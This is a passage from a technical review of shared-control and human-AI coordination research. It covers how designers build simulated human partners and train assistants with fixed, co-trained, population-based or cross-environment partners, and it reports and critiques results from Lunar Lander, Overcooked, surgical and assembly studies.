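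In the block-moving grid world, the new method learned more slowly than Du and colleagues' method with two blocks but matched its performance, and it did much better with five or more. It also worked in *Overcooked*, a cooking game in which two players control separate characters to prepare dishes. In a cramped kitchen, the team scored 91 with the new method, 69 with an assistant that moved at random, 39 with an assistant that inferred the person's reward and 5 with Du and colleagues' method. The assistant's partner was a program that imitated recorded human play, so these results show that the estimate works in larger environments but don't show how people would respond to it.

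### Other people in the room

An assistant that expands one person's options may reduce someone else's. In *When Assisting One Disempowers Another*, Yang, Cakmak and colleagues (2025) placed a user, a bystander and an assistant in small grid worlds with movable boxes. The assistant learned to help the user, either by raising her effective empowerment or by inferring her goal. The researchers then tested whether the bystander had less effective empowerment than with an assistant that acted at random.

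Depending on what the assistant could do, the bystander lost out in 27% to 56% of layouts with the empowerment objective and in 49% to 96% with goal inference. When the assistant could move any box and freeze the bystander for three steps, goal inference gave its highest rate, 96%, and the empowerment objective gave its lowest, 27%. Yang and colleagues suggest that an assistant focused on the user's goal treats the bystander's movements as interference, whereas their empowerment estimate already assumes that the bystander moves at random.

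These rates count any loss, however small, and they depend on the comparison with a random assistant. In one layout the bystander began behind a box in a corner, and the trained assistant didn't move the box. That counts as a loss because an assistant moving boxes at random sometimes frees the bystander, although the bystander would have been no worse off than with no assistant.

One remedy is to reward the agent for the sum of both people's empowerment. In 106 layouts where the original objective had harmed the bystander, this joint objective increased the bystander's empowerment in 52% and made no significant difference in the rest. It also significantly reduced the user's reward. The researchers weighted the two people equally, but they say there is no ground truth about whom to prioritise.

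## Building a simulated partner

A simulated partner has to supply a command at every step of training, whatever the assistant has just done. An assistant that is still learning puts the craft in situations no pilot would reach alone, so a partner that behaves sensibly only in ordinary flight is little use. Some designers start with a program that does the task well and make it worse. Others write a rule for how people choose or push, or build the partner from recordings of people.

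### An expert with added noise or lag

Reddy and colleagues made their slow and noisy pilots by giving a program the coordinates of the landing site, training it until it could land, and then corrupting its output. The slow pilot has a 0.85 chance of repeating its last action on each frame, so it makes a new choice every 6.7 frames on average, or about every 0.13 seconds. That is close to a quick human reaction time, but the slow pilot bases its choice on the current frame, whereas a person responds to what she saw a moment ago.

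The noisy pilot acts at random in 30% of frames, but one in six of those actions is right by chance, so it errs in only 25%. Most of these errors last a fiftieth of a second and push the craft in unrelated directions, so many cancel out before it has moved much. A person who presses the wrong key holds it for longer, so the craft drifts.

Pilots with the same name can also differ between papers. Schaff and Walter set the repeat probability to 0.8 and the share of random actions to 0.5. Yoneda, Sun and colleagues (2023), in *To the Noise and Back*, kept the original values for Lunar Lander but used 60% random actions in a version where the craft flies to a point in the air. They used these pilots only to test their assistant, which trains without any pilot. A success rate "with a noisy pilot" is therefore hard to interpret without the noise level.

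This kind of partner requires an expert but no human data. Producing an expert takes some computing time in a video game, but in robotic assembly it may be the hardest part of the project. Sha and colleagues point out that once a competent autonomous program exists, teleoperation is often no longer the bottleneck.

### A noisily rational partner

People make small mistakes more often than disastrous ones. The *Boltzmann* model, also called the noisily rational model, expresses this by making the probability of each action grow exponentially with its value:

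$$\pi_h(a^h \mid s, g) = \frac{\exp\bigl(\beta\, Q(s, a^h; g)\bigr)}{\sum_{b} \exp\bigl(\beta\, Q(s, b; g)\bigr)}.$$

Here $Q(s, a^h; g)$ is the value of action $a^h$ to someone whose goal is $g$, and the sum runs over all actions $b$ she could take. The number $\beta$ sets how reliably she picks the best action. As *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) explains, her choices are completely random at $\beta = 0$ and approach optimal as $\beta$ goes to infinity.

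Suppose four actions are worth 10, 8, 2 and 0 points to the pilot. The last row gives the noisy pilot with 30% random actions for comparison.

| Partner | Worth 10 | Worth 8 | Worth 2 | Worth 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Boltzmann, $\beta = 0.1$ | 38% | 31% | 17% | 14% |
| Boltzmann, $\beta = 0.5$ | 72% | 26% | 1.3% | 0.5% |
| Boltzmann, $\beta = 2$ | 98% | 2% | almost 0 | almost 0 |
| 30% random actions | 77.5% | 7.5% | 7.5% | 7.5% |

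The noisy pilot picks the second-best and worst actions equally often, whereas the Boltzmann pilot with $\beta = 0.5$ picks the second best about 55 times as often as the worst.

The effect of $\beta$ depends on the scale of the reward. If the designer multiplies every reward by ten, the same $\beta$ produces a far more reliable partner. Designers therefore usually fit $\beta$ to data. For example, if a recorded pilot picks the better of two actions 80% of the time, and the two differ by 2 points, then $\exp(2\beta) = 0.8/0.2 = 4$ and $\beta$ is about 0.69.

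The formula still needs the value of every action for every goal, which is as much work as training an expert. It also has several flaws that matter for shared control. One is that its predictions depend on how many similar options are listed. Suppose an obstacle is ahead and the paths around it are equally good, but the programmer has listed one path on the left and three nearly identical ones on the right. The simulated pilot then goes right 75% of the time. *LESS is More* (2020) traces this to the model's origin in choices among a few distinct options, and corrects for it by accounting for how similar each path is to the others.

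Another problem is that a Boltzmann partner can never prefer a worse action to a better one. *When Humans Aren't Optimal* (2020) notes that choosing at random is the closest it can come to imitating a person with poor judgement. It cannot imitate someone who habitually takes bad risks, so the paper proposes a risk-aware model that distorts both the probabilities of outcomes and their rewards.

The model also treats each mistake as independent of earlier ones. In an example from *The Boltzmann Policy Distribution* (Laidlaw and Dragan, 2022), a commuter keeps taking the worse of two routes, and on the fifth day the model still confidently predicts the better one. The paper's alternative assigns probabilities to whole policies, so a partner drawn from it can make the same kind of mistake throughout an episode. Without a change like this, a Boltzmann pilot that chooses anew at every frame switches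 actions unrealistically often, about 20 times a second with the values above and $\beta = 0.5$.

Other researchers have extended the formula. *Boltzmann State-Dependent Rationality* (2024) lets $\beta$ vary with the state, which could represent a pilot who flies well at altitude and badly near the ground. *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI* (2026) suggests mixing a Boltzmann chooser with a habitual policy that the person follows without deliberating.

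### A spring and a damper

When the person and the robot push on one instrument, a designer can describe the person's hand by a control law. For their surgical task, Zhang and colleagues used

$$f = K_p\,(p^{\text{ref}} - p) + K_d\,(v^{\text{ref}} - v),$$

where $p$ and $v$ are the position and velocity of the instrument's tip. The first term acts like a spring that pulls the tip towards a reference point, and the second like a damper that resists any departure from a reference speed. The reference point lies 4 centimetres ahead on a straight line to the goal, and the reference speed is 2 centimetres per second, falling near the end.

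The spring constant is 0.6 newtons per metre, so the partner pulls the tip forward with 0.024 newtons. If the tip is 2 centimetres to one side of the line, the partner also pulls it back toward the line with 0.012 newtons. The researchers cap the force at 0.03 newtons in each direction.

This partner takes little computation and is predictable and easy to analyse, but it has no rule for avoiding obstacles. When something is in the way, it keeps pulling towards the straight line, and the robot has to push the instrument round the obstacle against that pull. The robot can always overpower it because the robot can push with up to 0.04 newtons. In the later tests with real operators, the interface let their commands reach 0.04 newtons too, so the robot was no longer guaranteed to overpower them.

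Zhang and colleagues chose the constants to give stable motion and a practical completion time, and they state that they did not derive them from operators. A fixed law like this also needs a known path, so it suits tasks where the person supplies force rather than choosing a destination.

### Learning under human limits

The slow pilot was trained with perfect reactions and slowed down only afterwards, so it never learned to compensate, whereas a person with slow reactions learns to act early. Simmons, De Ath and Everson (2026) reproduce this adaptation in *Cognitively Constrained Partners for Zero-Shot Coordination in Real-Time Partitioned Control* by training the partner with its limits already in place.

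The simulated partners fly a version of Lunar Lander and see the craft with an average delay of 80 to 110 milliseconds. Their commands take another 60 to 80 milliseconds to reach the engines. They must wait 120 to 150 milliseconds between new commands and hold each key for at least 80 milliseconds. These ranges come from published measurements of human performance. The actual delays vary at random, with occasional long ones to represent lapses of attention.

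The partner's perception is also limited. It notices a change in speed only above a threshold of 7% to 11%, and a change in tilt only above 4.5% to 8%, with adjustments for small values. For example, if its threshold is 10% and it last registered a descent speed of 10, it keeps acting as if the speed were 10 until the true speed reaches 11. The researchers acknowledge that the rate of turning is not filtered, so the partner could use it to work out the tilt that it isn't supposed to see.

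Each of the 45 training partners has its own limits and learns to fly the whole craft alone. The researchers then stop training it and let it control only the side engines, while the assistant controls the main one. Neither can land without the other, so the division of labour is stricter than in most shared control.

To check the partners' realism, Simmons and colleagues asked 20 people from their department and their colleagues to fly alone for ten episodes each, then compared 22 features of their flying with the partners'. On a distance measure that is zero for identical groups, partners with limits were 4.12 from the people and partners without limits were 7.41. Two random halves of the human group were typically 1.19 apart. The limits bring the partners closer to people, but the limited partners are still easy to tell apart from them.

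The constrained partners matched people more closely in how often they pressed keys than in how long they took to correct a tilt. People pressed the side-engine keys 0.94 times a second, compared with 1.62 times for the constrained partners and 6.12 for the unconstrained ones. People took 286 milliseconds to correct a tilt, while the constrained partners took only 131. These figures all come from solo flying, and the researchers have not yet tested the resulting assistants with people.

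A partner can also keep learning while the assistant learns, which is called co-training. Zhang and colleagues tried this as an alternative to their spring and damper, with both the partner and the assistant starting from scratch. Co-training needs no recordings or expert, but nothing in it ensures that the partner behaves like a person. Zhang and colleagues call the result "not a validated model of human neuromuscular behavior".

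### Copying recorded people

*Behavioural cloning* trains a neural network to predict what a recorded person did in each situation. Given pairs of states and commands, it adjusts the network's parameters $\theta$ to maximise

$$\sum_t \log \pi_\theta(a^h_t \mid s_t).$$

Behavioural cloning needs no reward, list of goals or theory of human error, but the network learns only about situations in the recordings. A small error takes the craft somewhere slightly unfamiliar, where the next prediction is worse. If a clone had a 1% chance per frame of leaving familiar situations (an invented figure), there would be a 63% chance that it had left them within 100 frames, or two seconds. An assistant adds to the problem by steering the craft into situations that the recorded person never met.

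Schaff and Walter recorded 100 Lunar Lander episodes from nine novices and trained a clone of each novice. While training the assistant, they switched between clones at random, about once every thousand steps, to give it a partner with varied strategies and errors. The clones could hardly fly on their own, succeeding in 0.3% of episodes and crashing in 99.6%.

Despite that, the clones crashed far less often with an assistant trained with clones than with assistants trained with simpler partners. The researchers trained separate assistants with slow, noisy and cloned pilots, then tested each with the clones. The clones crashed in 98.8% of episodes with the assistant trained with the slow pilot, 48.1% with the one trained with the noisy pilot, and 1.5% with the one trained with clones.

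That assistant kept the clones safe but did not get them to the landing site, and their success rate stayed at 0.3%. Real people landed 90% of the time with the same assistant. Unlike the clones, they could fly to a destination and mainly needed help staying upright and slow.

Clones may not be the best training partners. The assistant trained with the noisy pilot had the highest success rate with all three kinds of simulated pilot, including the clones (14.7%). Schaff and Walter tested only the clone-trained assistant with people, so nobody knows whether the assistant trained with the noisy pilot would have done as well.

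With enough recordings, clones can be much better. The *Ad-Hoc Human-AI Coordination Challenge* (2025) provides simulated human players, built from a large collection of human games, for the cooperative card game Hanabi. A simulated partner can also combine imitation with planning. *AssistanceZero* found that its most useful human models for a Minecraft building task used piKL, which searches ahead for good moves while staying close to what an imitation model would do. The person and the assistant have separate bodies in that task, so it is unclear whether the advantage would carry over to a shared joystick.

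Language models can act as simulated partners without recordings of the task because they have already learned from large amounts of human text. *LLMs as Policy-Agnostic Teammates* (2025) explores them as human stand-ins in mixed teams. The case for using them in shared control is weak so far. *A Dynamic and High-Precision Method for Scenario-Based HRA Synthetic Data Collection* (2025) cites a finding that models which match people in some respects still react to small changes that barely affect people. Text also contains little about how a hand moves from one fiftieth of a second to the next. A language model may be a reasonable partner for approving or rejecting proposals, because those decisions are slow and expressed in words.

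### Replaying what a person did

Sha and colleagues needed a simulated partner for three assembly tasks in which parts fit with less than a millimetre to spare: meshing a gear, inserting a peg and threading a nut. The operator moves a small replica arm, and the robot arm follows. The team had less than five minutes of recordings for each task, including some failed attempts. At 15 commands a second, that is fewer than 4,500 commands per task.

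With so little data they avoided training a network to imitate the operator. Their partner looks up what she did in a similar position and does it again. Each command consists of a target position $p$ for the robot's hand, a target orientation $q$ and a gripper setting $u$. The distance between two of these is

$$d = \alpha_1 \lVert p - p' \rVert + \alpha_2\, d_{\text{rot}}(q, q') + \alpha_3\, |u - u'|,$$

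where $d_{\text{rot}}$ is the angle between the orientations. The researchers tuned the three weights so that the nearest recorded command predicted the recorded behaviour as well as possible.

The partner finds the $k$ nearest recorded commands and picks one at random, favouring close matches:

$$P(i) \propto \exp(-d_i / \tau).$$

This is the Boltzmann formula with closeness in place of value. If three candidates are at distances 1, 2 and 4 and the temperature $\tau$ is 1, their probabilities are 71%, 26% and 3.5%.

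The partner then plays back a *chunk* of the chosen recording, 5 to 15 consecutive commands that together last between a third of a second and a second. Without chunks, it could switch recordings at every step. If the operator approached the peg from the left in one recording and from the right in another, the partner might waver between the two and not reach the peg from either side.

Pure playback would cover only a narrow set of movements, so the researchers also disturb the commands. They add a random offset $\varepsilon_t$ multiplied by a gate $m_t$ between 0 and 1:

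$$m_t = 0.8\, m_{t-1} + 0.2\, b_t,$$

where $b_t$ is 1 or 0 with equal probability. Starting from zero, three ones in a row raise the gate to 0.20, 0.36 and then 0.49. The strength of the disturbance therefore rises and falls gradually, though its direction changes at every step.

A retrieval partner's underlying commands always come from a real person, whereas a clone in an unfamiliar situation may output a command that no operator would give. The retrieval partner returns a recorded target position, which tends to bring the hand back to where a person has taken it before. This helps training, but it is realistic only if a person would also carry on as usual after the assistant had moved them off course.

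### The assistant that trained with it

At each step, the residual assistant receives 35 numbers, including the hand's position and speed, the positions of the parts relative to the hand, its own last correction and the partner's command. It outputs a correction to the position, orientation and grip. It does not explicitly estimate the goal.

A success earns 30 points, while dropping the part or running out of time loses 50. Smaller penalties discourage tilting, pressing hard, and large or jerky corrections. The researchers tuned the simulator's friction and control settings to match the real recordings, then varied the control settings by up to 5% during training. They also added errors of about 2 millimetres to the positions of the parts. These errors are larger than the gap the parts have to fit through, so the assistant could not succeed by relying on the stated positions alone. The robot's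 hand also gives way slightly on contact, like a spring, which helps the part slide into place.

### Crossing assistants with partners

Sha and colleagues then tested this assistant in simulation with five partners: the retrieval partner, a clone trained on the same amount of human data, an expert, and slow and noisy versions of the expert. In each pair of scores, the first is for the partner alone and the second is for the partner with the assistant.

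| Test partner | Gear | Peg | Nut |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retrieval (used in training) | 0.87 → 1.00 | 0.85 → 0.99 | 0.16 → 0.81 |
| Clone | 0.84 → 0.97 | 0.71 → 0.83 | 0.03 → 0.21 |
| Slow expert | 0.97 → 0.99 | 0.94 → 0.92 | 0.49 → 0.65 |
| Noisy expert | 0.92 → 0.96 | 0.91 → 0.92 | 0.24 → 0.69 |
| Expert | 0.99 → 0.98 | 0.99 → 0.93 | 0.61 → 0.74 |

These scores measure average progress over 1,000 attempts, not success rates. For the gear and the peg, a score of 1 means the hand reached the right final position, and 0 means it was at least 15 centimetres away. A hand that stops 1.5 centimetres short of the hole scores 0.90 without having inserted anything. The nut-threading score is more informative because it depends on how much of the last 90 degrees of turning is complete.

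On that task, how much the assistant helps depends heavily on the partner. Progress rises from 0.16 to 0.81 with the retrieval partner but reaches only 0.21 with the clone, although both partners were built from similar amounts of human teleoperation. If a real operator behaved more like the clone than the retrieval partner, the training score would be a very poor predictor of how much the assistant would help her.

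The assistant can also make performance worse. On peg insertion, it lowers the expert's score from 0.99 to 0.93, which by the progress measure means that the hand ends up about a centimetre from its target on average instead of 1.5 millimetres.

To build the expert partner, the researchers recorded 2,000 successful attempts by their assistant working with the retrieval partner, then trained a network to imitate the combined behaviour. The slow and noisy partners are corrupted copies of that network, so three of the five test partners derive from the assistant they are used to test. The rise from 0.61 to 0.74 on nut threading is therefore weak evidence that the assistant could help an independent expert. Only the clone depends on neither the assistant nor the retrieval method, and its assisted score on the nut, 0.21, is the lowest of the five.

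The researchers also compared rival assistants, including one with the same design that trained with the clone. It lowered the clone's own scores on all three tasks, from 0.84 to 0.70 on the gear, from 0.71 to 0.40 on the peg and from 0.03 to 0.00 on the nut. They think this assistant rarely succeeded during training and settled for avoiding penalties, which is plausible because the clone made almost no progress with the nut. If so, the retrieval partner may be better for training because it is more competent, and the comparison can't show that it is more like a person.

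Two other rivals used guided diffusion, in which a network generates an action by removing noise from random numbers while the operator's command steers the result. The version trained on the expert's data beat the new assistant when the partner was the clone, scoring 0.89 against 0.83 on the peg and 0.34 against 0.21 on the nut. Its nut scores stayed between 0.24 and 0.34 with every partner. The researchers report that their own assistant loses the least performance when the partner changes, but on the nut this is truer of the rival, although the new assistant scored higher than the rival with the other four partners. The researchers also call the rival impractical because it needs expert data that a designer would not normally have.

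### Sixteen operators

In the test with people, 16 male students aged 20 to 30 each did one task using both direct teleoperation and the assistant. Twelve novices worked on the gear or the peg, making ten attempts per method for the gear and eight for the peg. Four experienced operators threaded the nut, making five attempts per method. Everyone had five minutes to practise each method and then alternated between the two.

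With the assistant, people succeeded more often on all three tasks, generally finished faster, and reported a lower workload and more satisfaction. The paper reports an improvement in success of up to 30% on the nut task. Four operators made only 20 attempts per method in total, so a gap of 30 percentage points would be six attempts.

On the gear task, novices also tried the assistant trained with the clone. They did better with the assistant trained with the retrieval partner, and felt that it acted more in line with their intentions. This is the only direct evidence from people that the retrieval partner is the better choice, but the clone-trained assistant was easy to outperform, because it had made the clone itself perform worse.

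The researchers also used the recordings to train a robot to mesh gears alone. Robots trained on assisted attempts inserted the gear in 11 of 20 trials, compared with 1 of 20 for those trained on direct teleoperation. When both sets contained the same number of successful demonstrations, the results were 9 and 0, so the assisted recordings were better examples, not just more numerous. The assistant's corrections make the recordings better for training a robot but a poor source for the next simulated partner. A partner built from the executed movements would imitate the human and the assistant together, as the expert does.

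Sha and colleagues say their method's main assumption is that people behave the same way with the assistant as they did when they recorded the data alone. But the instruction sheet in their own study told participants to focus on "high-level, coarse motions" when using the assistant, and said it would complete the insertion once the robot was close. An operator who follows this advice stops making the many fine adjustments seen in the recordings. The assistant still helped, so it evidently tolerates some change in behaviour, but they did not measure how much the operators' commands differed from those of the simulated partner.

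## Training with one partner, a learning partner or many

After choosing a reward, a combination rule and a simulated partner, the designer still has to decide how many partners the assistant trains with and whether they learn too. In the earlier examples, Sha and colleagues used one retrieval partner that never changed. Zhang, Handwerker and Varga let a surgical robot's partner learn alongside it, and Simmons and colleagues used 45 frozen partners.

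### A partner that never changes

Training with a fixed partner takes five steps:

1. Build the partner's policy $\pi_h$ and freeze it.
2. Start an episode with a random state and goal, and give the goal only to the partner.
3. At each step, let the partner issue a command and the assistant choose its action. Execute the result of the combination rule and record the reward.
4. After a batch of episodes, update the assistant's network only.
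5. Repeat from step 2 until the return stops rising.

Because the partner is fixed, the averages $\bar{T}$ and $\bar{R}$ are fixed too, so any single-agent algorithm will work. The aim is a *best response*, the policy that has the highest return with this partner. A best response exploits the partner's quirks. If a simulated pilot always overshoots by two metres, the assistant learns to subtract two metres, and a person who doesn't overshoot will then land two metres short.

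### Two learners at once

In co-training, step 4 updates both networks. *Self-play* is the special case where copies of one network play both roles. It suits games where both players have the same controls, but in shared control the roles usually differ, so each role needs its own network.

Training two learners together is difficult because each is part of the other's environment. The averages $\bar{T}$ and $\bar{R}$ depend on the partner's policy, so they change whenever that policy does, even though the physics stays the same. Suppose the partner brakes too late at first and the assistant learns to brake for it. Once the partner has learned to brake in time, the same correction stops the craft short. The assistant's older experience is then misleading, and the partner's older experience becomes misleading in the same way as the assistant changes.

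A *central critic* reduces this problem. Many algorithms split a learner into an *actor*, which chooses actions, and a *critic*, which estimates the return to expect. The algorithm makes an action more likely if it turns out better than the critic's estimate. Only training uses the critic, so it can have information that the actor will lack later. In shared control, a central critic can take both actions and the hidden goal as inputs, while the two actors keep their limited views:

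$$Q(s, g, a^h, a), \qquad \pi_h(a^h \mid s, g), \qquad \pi(a \mid s, a^h).$$

If a sensible correction coincides with a terrible command, a critic that receives only the correction as input will assign it a low value. A central critic also receives the command, so it can learn that the command caused the poor result. But $Q$ also depends on how the partner will act later in the episode, and the next policy update changes that behaviour, so the environment still shifts. The self-play baseline in *Beyond Partner Diversity* (2026), a study of human–machine teams, uses MAPPO, an algorithm with a central critic.

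### Each pair has its own convention

Even when co-training works perfectly, the assistant can still fail with other partners. Suppose the assistant and its partner each choose left or right at the same time and score 1 if they match.

| | Assistant: left | Assistant: right |
|---|---|---|
| **Partner: left** | 1 | 0 |
| **Partner: right** | 0 | 1 |

If the partner happens to choose left 55% of the time early in training, left is the assistant's better choice. As the assistant chooses left more often, left becomes better for the partner too, and soon both always choose it. Another run, with different random starting weights, may settle on right. Both pairs score 1, and neither would gain by changing.

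When an assistant from one run is paired with a partner from another, the two match half the time, because half of all runs end on left and half on right. Each combination scores either 1 or 0, so the average is 0.5. Training scores don't reveal the mismatches, because every assistant scored perfectly with the partner it trained with.

Here, an assistant that sees the person's command first could copy it. In shared control, the convention can instead be about what the command means. If the partner knows the landing site and the assistant doesn't, "press left to go left" and "press left to go right" work equally well for a pair trained together, but a person will expect the first.

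The problem gets worse when a task allows more conventions. In *Shaping Zero-Shot Coordination via State Blocking*, Kang, Lee and colleagues (2026) trained teams of four agents to each reach a different destination. There are 24 ways to assign the four destinations. Agents trained through self-play scored 990 with their own teammates but 77 with agents from independent training runs.

### The case for human data

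In *On the Utility of Learning about Humans for Human-AI Coordination*, Carroll, Shah and colleagues (2019) tested whether agents trained without people can work with people. Self-play had produced agents that beat human experts at games such as Go, but in those games an opponent's mistake can only help the agent. When an agent and its partner share a reward, a partner's mistake that the agent did not expect lowers the reward for both.

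They built a simplified version of the video game *Overcooked*, in which two cooks put three onions in a pot, wait for the soup to cook, put it on a dish and serve it for 20 points. Its five kitchens pose different problems. In one, the cooks keep bumping into each other, and in another, neither can serve a dish alone.

For each kitchen, the researchers recorded about 16 games between people and split them in half. They trained a clone on each half, using one as the training partner and the other as a "proxy human" for testing. The main agent learned with PPO, a standard reinforcement-learning algorithm. It started in self-play and gradually moved to playing with the clone, which worked better than playing with the clone from the start.

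The comparison agents learned either by self-play or in a population whose members played each other. In the population, copies of the best agents regularly replaced the worst. Both kinds of agent scored very well when paired with themselves, but with the proxy human they struggled to match even a clone used directly as the agent. The agent trained with the clone did better, and its score came closer to that of an agent trained with the proxy itself.

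A good human model also helped a planning program, but an inaccurate one could be worse than none. A planner that used the training clone as its model of the partner got stuck in loops when paired with the proxy human, although both were cloned from people playing in the same kitchen.

Sixty people recruited online then played all five kitchens, each person with only one type of agent. The agent trained with the clone scored significantly higher than the self-play agent ($p = 0.01$) and the population-trained agent ($p < 0.01$). It scored highest in three kitchens and about the same as the better of the other agents in the remaining two. Its advantage was smaller than in simulation, and Carroll and colleagues suggest this is because real people, unlike the proxy, learned to work around the self-play agents' habits.

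Some of those habits were easy to see. In a kitchen with two pots, the self-play agent used only one and waited beside it while its human partner filled the other. In a ring-shaped kitchen, it usually kept to one direction and repeatedly collided with people until they gave way. The agent trained with the clone used both pots and often followed the person's choice of route.

The study shows that a rough human model can be better than none, but the reason is less certain. The clone also behaved more randomly than a self-play partner, so it may have helped only by exposing the agent to more situations. The researchers thought this unlikely but accepted that training across a wide enough range of situations might recover most of the loss, a possibility that later work investigated.

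### Many partners without human data

Training with a population has two stages:

1. Run self-play or co-training $N$ times, starting from different random weights each time.
2. Save a copy of each partner at several points in training and freeze all the copies.
3. Draw one copy at random for each episode and let the assistant play with it.
4. Update the assistant only, and repeat from step 3.

The assistant then maximises its average return over the population $\mathcal{P}$:

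$$\max_\pi \; \mathbb{E}_{\pi_i \sim \mathcal{P}}\left[J(\pi, \pi_i)\right].$$

In one round of the matching game, training with a population doesn't help, because every strategy scores 0.5 against partners split evenly between left and right. Over ten rounds, an assistant with a memory can guess once and then copy what its partner did, for an average of 0.95. An assistant from a single co-trained pair still averages 0.5 with unfamiliar partners. The benefit of a population therefore depends on whether the assistant has time to identify its partner. The partners must also stay frozen, or they would adapt to the assistant and form a new shared convention.

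In *Collaborating with Humans without Human Data*, Strouse, McKee and colleagues (2021) called this method *fictitious co-play*. They trained 32 self-play agents per kitchen and saved a copy of each at the start of training, when it reached half its final score, and at the end. The final copies followed different conventions, and the earlier ones represented less skilled players without requiring extra training.

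The early copies mattered a great deal. The table gives the average number of soups per episode in their version of *Overcooked*.

| Test partner | Trained with early copies | Trained with final copies only |
|---|---|---|
| Clone of people | 10.6 | 4.7 |
| Varied self-play agents | 11.2 | 6.9 |
| Untrained agents | 8.6 | 1.0 |

Varying the size and memory of the partners' networks raised the score with the human clone from 4.7 to 7.0 when early copies were absent, but added nothing when they were present.

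Next, 114 people each played 20 one-minute games with a mixture of agents. Teams with the fictitious co-play agent delivered the most soups ($p < 0.001$ against each alternative), and people preferred it to every other agent, including one trained with a clone ($p < 0.05$). In most kitchens it stood still less than the other agents, which suggests fewer collisions. It also used both pots almost equally, as people did.

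This is weaker evidence against using human data than it seems, because the clone was a poor baseline. Strouse and colleagues had only five human games per kitchen and trained the clone on half of that data, while Carroll and colleagues had about 16. The comparison also set a single clone against 96 frozen copies, so it cannot separate the value of human data from the value of variety. Strouse and colleagues suggest combining the two.

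### Partners chosen to be different

Independent training runs don't guarantee a useful variety of partners. *PopGen* (2026) tested agents with partners that did only part of the cooking. One partner put onions in the pot but never started the cooking or served. The self-play agent picked up a dish about 22 times per episode but never served a soup. The fictitious co-play agent also served none. The paper's own agent, PopPlay, served 0.72 soups per episode by taking on more of the missing work. With partners that only served, PopPlay fetched the onions itself, while the self-play agent fetched none.

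Some methods therefore train the partners to differ. BRDiv, as *Benchmarking the Limits of In-Context Reinforcement Learning for Ad-Hoc Teamwork* (2026) describes it, pairs each partner $\pi_k$ with its own best response $BR_k$ and minimises

$$\mathcal{L}(\pi_k) = -2\, J(\pi_k, \pi_k) + 0.5 \sum_{j \ne k} J(\pi_k, BR_j).$$

A partner has a low loss if it plays well with a copy of itself and badly with the other partners' best responses. With two partners in the matching game, each partner's loss is −1.5 if both choose left and −2 if one chooses left and the other right. The method therefore favours a population that contains both conventions. However, a partner can also score badly with others by behaving in ways no person would, which the formula does not penalise.

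Kang and colleagues create varied partners by penalising them for entering certain states. In the matching game, a large enough penalty for going left would produce a partner that goes right. One network takes the list of penalised states as input, so it can play many partners without a separate training run for each. The algorithm gradually stops penalising states that are essential to the task, such as the place where a cook picks up a plate.

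In the four-destination task, this method scored 957 when paired with agents from independent runs, compared with 236 for fictitious co-play. The researchers tuned its settings separately for each environment. The task also has obvious alternative conventions that penalties can bring out, so the gap may be smaller in other tasks.

ROTATE instead creates partners while the assistant is learning, according to *JaxAHT* (2026), which presents a software library for this kind of research. Each new partner targets the assistant's current weaknesses. This focuses training on situations where the assistant still fails, but those failures may never arise with a person.

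### One partner in many kitchens

Jha, Carvalho and colleagues (2025), in *Cross-environment Cooperation Enables Zero-shot Multi-agent Coordination*, varied the environment instead of the partner. Their agent learned only by self-play, but each game could use a new kitchen from a generator with about $10^{17}$ possible layouts. A habit such as "walk three squares left and use the pot" fails when the pot has moved, so the agent has to learn more general ways of cooking with a partner.

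In a small grid game, two agents start on opposite sides and earn points when they stand on different target squares. With fixed positions, self-play agents from different training runs often chose incompatible targets. Agents trained with fictitious co-play did better but failed once the squares moved. An agent trained with random positions scored 0.931 with unfamiliar partners on a layout it had not trained on, compared with 0.955 for a perfect player.

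In *Overcooked*, the researchers trained every method for 3 billion steps, then recruited 80 people and assigned 40 to each of two difficult kitchens. The cross-environment agent had never trained in either kitchen, yet it scored higher with people ($p < 0.001$) than fictitious co-play, which had trained there. It scored lower than E3T, which had also trained there. E3T is a form of self-play in which one player acts partly at random and an extra network predicts the partner's actions.

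People nevertheless rated the cross-environment agent as the better partner. It collided with them least, and they found it the most adaptive and least frustrating. They rated a version with further training in the test kitchen significantly higher than E3T ($p < 0.01$). Jha and colleagues suggest that an agent that follows a person's lead may score lower when that person has a poor plan. That trade-off could be reasonable for an assistant in shared control.

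E3T and fictitious co-play scored zero with unfamiliar agents in 100 new kitchens. An assistant trained in only one workplace may therefore fail when someone moves the furniture, even if it works well with many kinds of people.

### Varying both

Conventions can still work when the environment changes. If the task is to meet at one of two targets, "always take the upper one" works wherever the targets are, and so does "always take the lower one". Zhang, Liang and colleagues (2026) used a task of this kind in *Unifying Partner and Environment Diversity to Improve Human-AI Coordination* and found that agents trained across environments did well in new layouts with familiar partners but lost much of their score with unfamiliar ones.

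Their method, *cross-environment co-play*, applies the two-stage population procedure across many layouts. Each partner learns by self-play in varied layouts, and the researchers save it at several levels of skill. A new agent then trains with the frozen partners, again in varied layouts. Jha and colleagues had tried a similar combination without much success. Zhang, Liang and colleagues added a second task, predicting the next state:

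$$\text{objective} = J(\pi) - \lambda\, \mathcal{L}_{\text{pred}}.$$

The prediction loss $\mathcal{L}_{\text{pred}}$ is high when the agent gives a low probability to what happens next. The next state depends on both the environment and the partner, so a good prediction requires information about each. Removing this loss clearly lowered scores with unfamiliar agents. In the meeting task with two new targets and a new partner, the full method scored about twice as high as training across environments alone.

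They then tested six agents with 73 people in the same two difficult kitchens. Cross-environment co-play scored significantly higher than each of the other five, including fictitious co-play and the cross-environment agent, although it had not trained in either kitchen. People also rated it more adaptable, less frustrating and less of a hindrance.

This is the strongest recent evidence from human participants for varying both partners and environments. The paper calls the result state of the art, but its human study left out E3T, which scored higher than the cross-environment agent when paired with people in the study by Jha and colleagues. It also included no agent trained with a human model, so it is still unclear whether a good human model adds anything to a large, varied population. Both studies used the same two kitchens and games of only 200 steps, and the person and the agent controlled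 separate bodies, so the result may not carry over to a joystick that the person and the assistant share.

In some tasks, an assistant can't avoid conventions by being general. *ConventionPlay* (2026) argues that this is often true when the partners are people, because social norms guide their behaviour. Training with a varied population of partners can prepare an assistant to recognise a convention, but the population has to include the conventions that people use.

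### Helping to build an unknown house

The kitchens all have the same known goal, to serve soup. *AssistanceZero* studies a game in which only the person knows the goal, which is one of an enormous number of possibilities. The person sees the plan of a house in a Minecraft-like world, and the assistant has to infer the plan from what she builds. They earn 1 point each time either of them correctly places or removes a block, and lose 1 for each mistake.

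*AssistanceZero* first used PPO to train an assistant alongside a fixed model cloned from human builders. The assistant built essentially none of the house. Placing a block is only worthwhile if it is more likely to be right than wrong, and an assistant that knows little about the plan will usually place the wrong one. The assistant therefore learned early to do almost nothing, so it never found out how to help. Extra rewards and hints raised its share of the house to only 7%.

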